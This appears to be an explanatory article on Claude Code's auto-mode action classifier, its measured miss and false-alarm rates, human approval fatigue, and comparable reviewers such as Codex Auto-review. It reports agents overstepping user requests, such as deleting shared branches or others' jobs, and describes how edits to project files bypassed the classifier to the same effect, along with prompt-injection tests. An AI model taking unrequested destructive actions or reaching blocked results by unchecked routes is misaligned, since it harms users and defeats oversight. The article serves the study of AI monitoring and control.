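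The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so they can't bias the classifier toward approval. It also removes the results of earlier actions, so instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier. A separate probe checks what Claude reads for such instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.

This protection can deprive the classifier of information it needs. Suppose a user writes "cancel my job", and Claude looks up the running jobs and picks one with a similar name. The classifier has no access to the list, so it may not be able to distinguish the user's job from a colleague's.

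The check has two stages. In the first, the model outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides. If the second stage also blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the developer for approval, or stops if it is running unattended.

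A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry and doesn't interrupt anyone. Developers can also keep some decisions for themselves by setting rules that make Claude Code refuse an action or ask about it. According to Anthropic's documentation, these rules apply before the classifier does. Auto mode ignores the very broad permissions that many users had set up.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

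Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

For every 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage would block 850. The second stage clears about 810 of these and leaves 40. But it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. On the 52 real cases, the first stage caught 93.4%, and the second upheld about 89% of those decisions:

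93.4% × 89% ≈ 83%

The second stage thus reversed about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the correct ones. If ten actions in 10,000 were dangerous, the second stage would prevent about 810 needless blocks and let through one more dangerous action.

Auto mode would hardly work without the second stage. In a session with 200 harmless actions for the classifier to check, the first stage alone would block about 17, close to the limit at which Claude Code returns to manual approval. The two stages together would block fewer than one on average.

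The 17% is based on only nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also drew the cases from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or somebody had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for the classifier to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to correct this, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

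Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. It then tried to measure how many people are that careful.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

For the study it published in August, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

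The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught a command, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

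If Claude Code had blocked every command that either the testers or the classifier rejected, it would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier caught alone. The testers did worst on the commands that the classifier missed, rejecting just 5% of them.

Detection also fell during a session. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's detection rate did not change with session length.

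This looks like alert fatigue, and the evidence is more direct than in most of the studies of security analysts. But even at the start, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Fatigue within the session can't explain those misses, so fewer prompts alone would not make people good reviewers. Some testers may already have had the habit of clicking "approve", and others may not have understood the commands.

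Part of the later fall may also be due to which people saw a dangerous command late. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous commands at random points. If it didn't, people who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing one, and they were probably less careful from the start.

### How much the tester study proves

The testers were not protecting their own work. A developer whose only copy of a database is at risk has a much stronger reason to read the prompt, and knows which files matter. Testers might reasonably have assumed that nothing in an artificial environment could do real damage. People who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, but having no work of their own at risk seems likely to have had a larger effect, so 13.6% is probably too low for developers working on something they value.

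Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It was about to make auto mode the default, and it advertises that teams using the feature complete about 25% more code changes. Customers who can leave Claude running for hours are likely to use more of it. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands. If they closely matched the classifier's rules, the 89% figure would overstate how well the classifier handles less obvious dangers.

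The study also measured only missed commands, so even a useless reviewer who rejected everything would have caught all 1,053. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for either the testers or the classifier in this experiment. The 0.4% from March suggests that the classifier wasn't blocking indiscriminately, but Anthropic has changed the classifier since then. At Gusto, one of the companies that use auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were correct.

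These are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as the detection rate of developers in general, but they are weaker reasons to think ordinary manual approval is safer than auto mode. To match the classifier, developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

Anthropic supports the comparison with data from real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, though, and people working on riskier systems may have preferred manual approval. The comparison could also be distorted if the safety systems flagged manual and auto sessions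 at different rates.

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

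In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test could reveal very little about the classifier. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the models or classifier it tested. Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying, shortly before the results came out, that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", which was too optimistic given Apollo's 7%.

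### A stress test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode in April and found that it missed 81% of unsafe actions.

The researchers wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Some named an exact target, while others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each environment contained items the user had authorised Claude to change and similar ones it had to leave alone. The researchers decided the correct targets beforehand, then used a Claude model to judge each of the 253 changes the agent attempted. A person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44.

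| Actions counted | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Auto mode raised the share of tasks that Claude completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%, or from 38 tasks to 42.

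Anthropic's exemption for file edits explains part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's own figure of 17%. The test environments kept lists of jobs and stored files inside the project. When the usual command wasn't available, Claude often edited the list instead, which had the same effect. Claude was using another available tool, not trying to evade the check. Older control-flow checks on programs could similarly be sidestepped through permitted jumps. Version control makes it easy to undo edits to ordinary code, but undoing an edit may come too late if another system has already acted on the changed file.

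The classifier missed 70.3% even of the actions it did check. The main reason is probably the type of request, since Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The classifier doesn't receive the earlier results that might show who owns each target. It was better at detecting a command that affected many items than a precise command aimed at the wrong item.

The two tests also used different criteria. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that someone had found worrying enough to reject or flag. Ji and colleagues counted any change to an unauthorised item as unsafe, including some changes that a developer might have considered minor.

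The false-positive rates can differ just as widely without either being wrong. Most actions in ordinary coding, such as running a test, are easy to recognise as harmless. Suppose 1% of harmless actions are as difficult as those in the stress test, and the classifier blocks 31.9% of them but only 0.08% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is then:

0.01 × 31.9% + 0.99 × 0.08% ≈ 0.4%

That matches Anthropic's figure. Thirteen of the 22 false alarms came from restarting services, where Claude often retried a blocked command, which raised the count.

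Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and don't accuse Anthropic of measuring incorrectly. But their requests were not unusual. Anthropic's March article gives "clean up old branches" and "cancel my job" as examples of vague instructions after which auto mode would block a risky deletion. In the stress test, auto mode let through 77% of the unsafe actions in the branch tasks and 53% of those in the job tasks.

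The test used one model and ran each request once. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, including the state of the project's files before a command that could discard unfinished work. This may have helped with some of the branch tasks. The improvements Anthropic listed in August don't include a check on ordinary edits inside the project.

The researchers also did not test people on the same tasks. A developer who knew the names of a colleague's jobs might have caught many of the mistakes, but the tester study gives little reason to assume the developer would have read the prompt.

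### Approval in other agents

OpenAI gave Codex a similar feature, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. It needs approval only to do something outside. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
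| Went to the automated reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that a sandbox cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The sandbox removed these prompts before any classifier had to judge them, but it works only if somebody configures it correctly, and an agent can still do damage inside it.

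Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic actions that went too far and approved 99.1% of a sample of real actions that users had approved. OpenAI treats the second figure as a measure of usability, since rejecting those actions would have caused friction. It is an imperfect measure of false alarms, because some users presumably approved actions they should have rejected. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review, and the company warns that it doesn't guarantee security.

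Surveys suggest that careless approval is common among developers whichever agent they use. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully and 21% said they approved by default. About a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". However, 77% said they paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This selective attention is sensible, but it works only if people can recognise such requests.

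Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven kinds of action, such as reading passwords and running destructive commands. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed code written by Claude or another agent and 67% among the rest, but this difference was not statistically significant.

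Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who give agents more freedom may hear about more problems, so the gap doesn't show that warnings make people careless, but it does suggest that another warning is unlikely to stop careless approvals.

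People can do considerably better when reviewing is their main task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages.

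| How participants gave permission | Average number of prompts | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Decided only on actions that a model referred to them | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The prompts in Yan's study described each action in plain language, and no participant had to answer more than 18. Both probably helped participants do better than Anthropic's testers. But people also had to reject different things in the two studies. Most of Yan's participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach but could have been useful.

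Reducing the number of prompts did not improve people's decisions in Yan's study. In the second group, the model correctly referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Participants in the third group could have banned whole categories of action, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan added some people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison with the other two is less reliable.

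### When human review still helps

People have limited attention, so asking them to approve more actions can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that the safest number of prompts is therefore below the maximum.

The tester study gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a session, five of them dangerous and spread evenly. If the developer is asked about every action, and catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 prompts and 5% of the rest, they catch an average of 0.31. If the developer is asked only about the roughly 47 actions that auto mode's first stage flags, those include 4.7 of the dangerous ones. At 17%, the developer catches 0.8 of them, more than twice as many with about a tenth of the prompts. If the second stage made the decisions instead of the developer, it would stop about 4.2.

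The example assumes that people pay no more attention when alarms are rarer and more often correct, though their attention might well improve. Even so, a developer would need to catch nearly 90% of the flagged dangers to match the second stage.

Attackers may also learn to exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks meant to cause approval fatigue or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless summary. A company that adds a prompt for every suspicious action could make it easier for attackers to cause approval fatigue.

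People are most useful when they have information that the classifier lacks. A developer knows whether a job belongs to a colleague and whether "clean up" was supposed to include deleting shared branches, and the classifier lacked this information in the stress test. A prompt that included the job's owner and a question about whether the user meant to cancel the job would draw on that knowledge. If the prompt shows only the command, the developer has to look up the owner.

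The form of the information also matters. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show line-by-line changes, were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without close review. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), however, people missed small but important errors when they had to read a long list of the agent's steps. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected results, but they often didn't do the one check that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on the tasks where they missed defects as on the others.

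Reviewing a plan before work begins requires one decision about the whole task instead of dozens about single commands. The 39% rejection rate shows at least that developers engage with plans. But a plan can't reveal a mistake that Claude makes later, so developers also need to be able to interrupt. Digital Watch Observatory's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt Claude more often during complex tasks. They seem to be shifting their attention to moments when something looks wrong.

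For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions. A developer can do this without going back to constant prompts by leaving auto mode on and adding a rule that requires approval for any command that changes the live system. Such a prompt might appear once a week, and the developer would have a good reason to read it.
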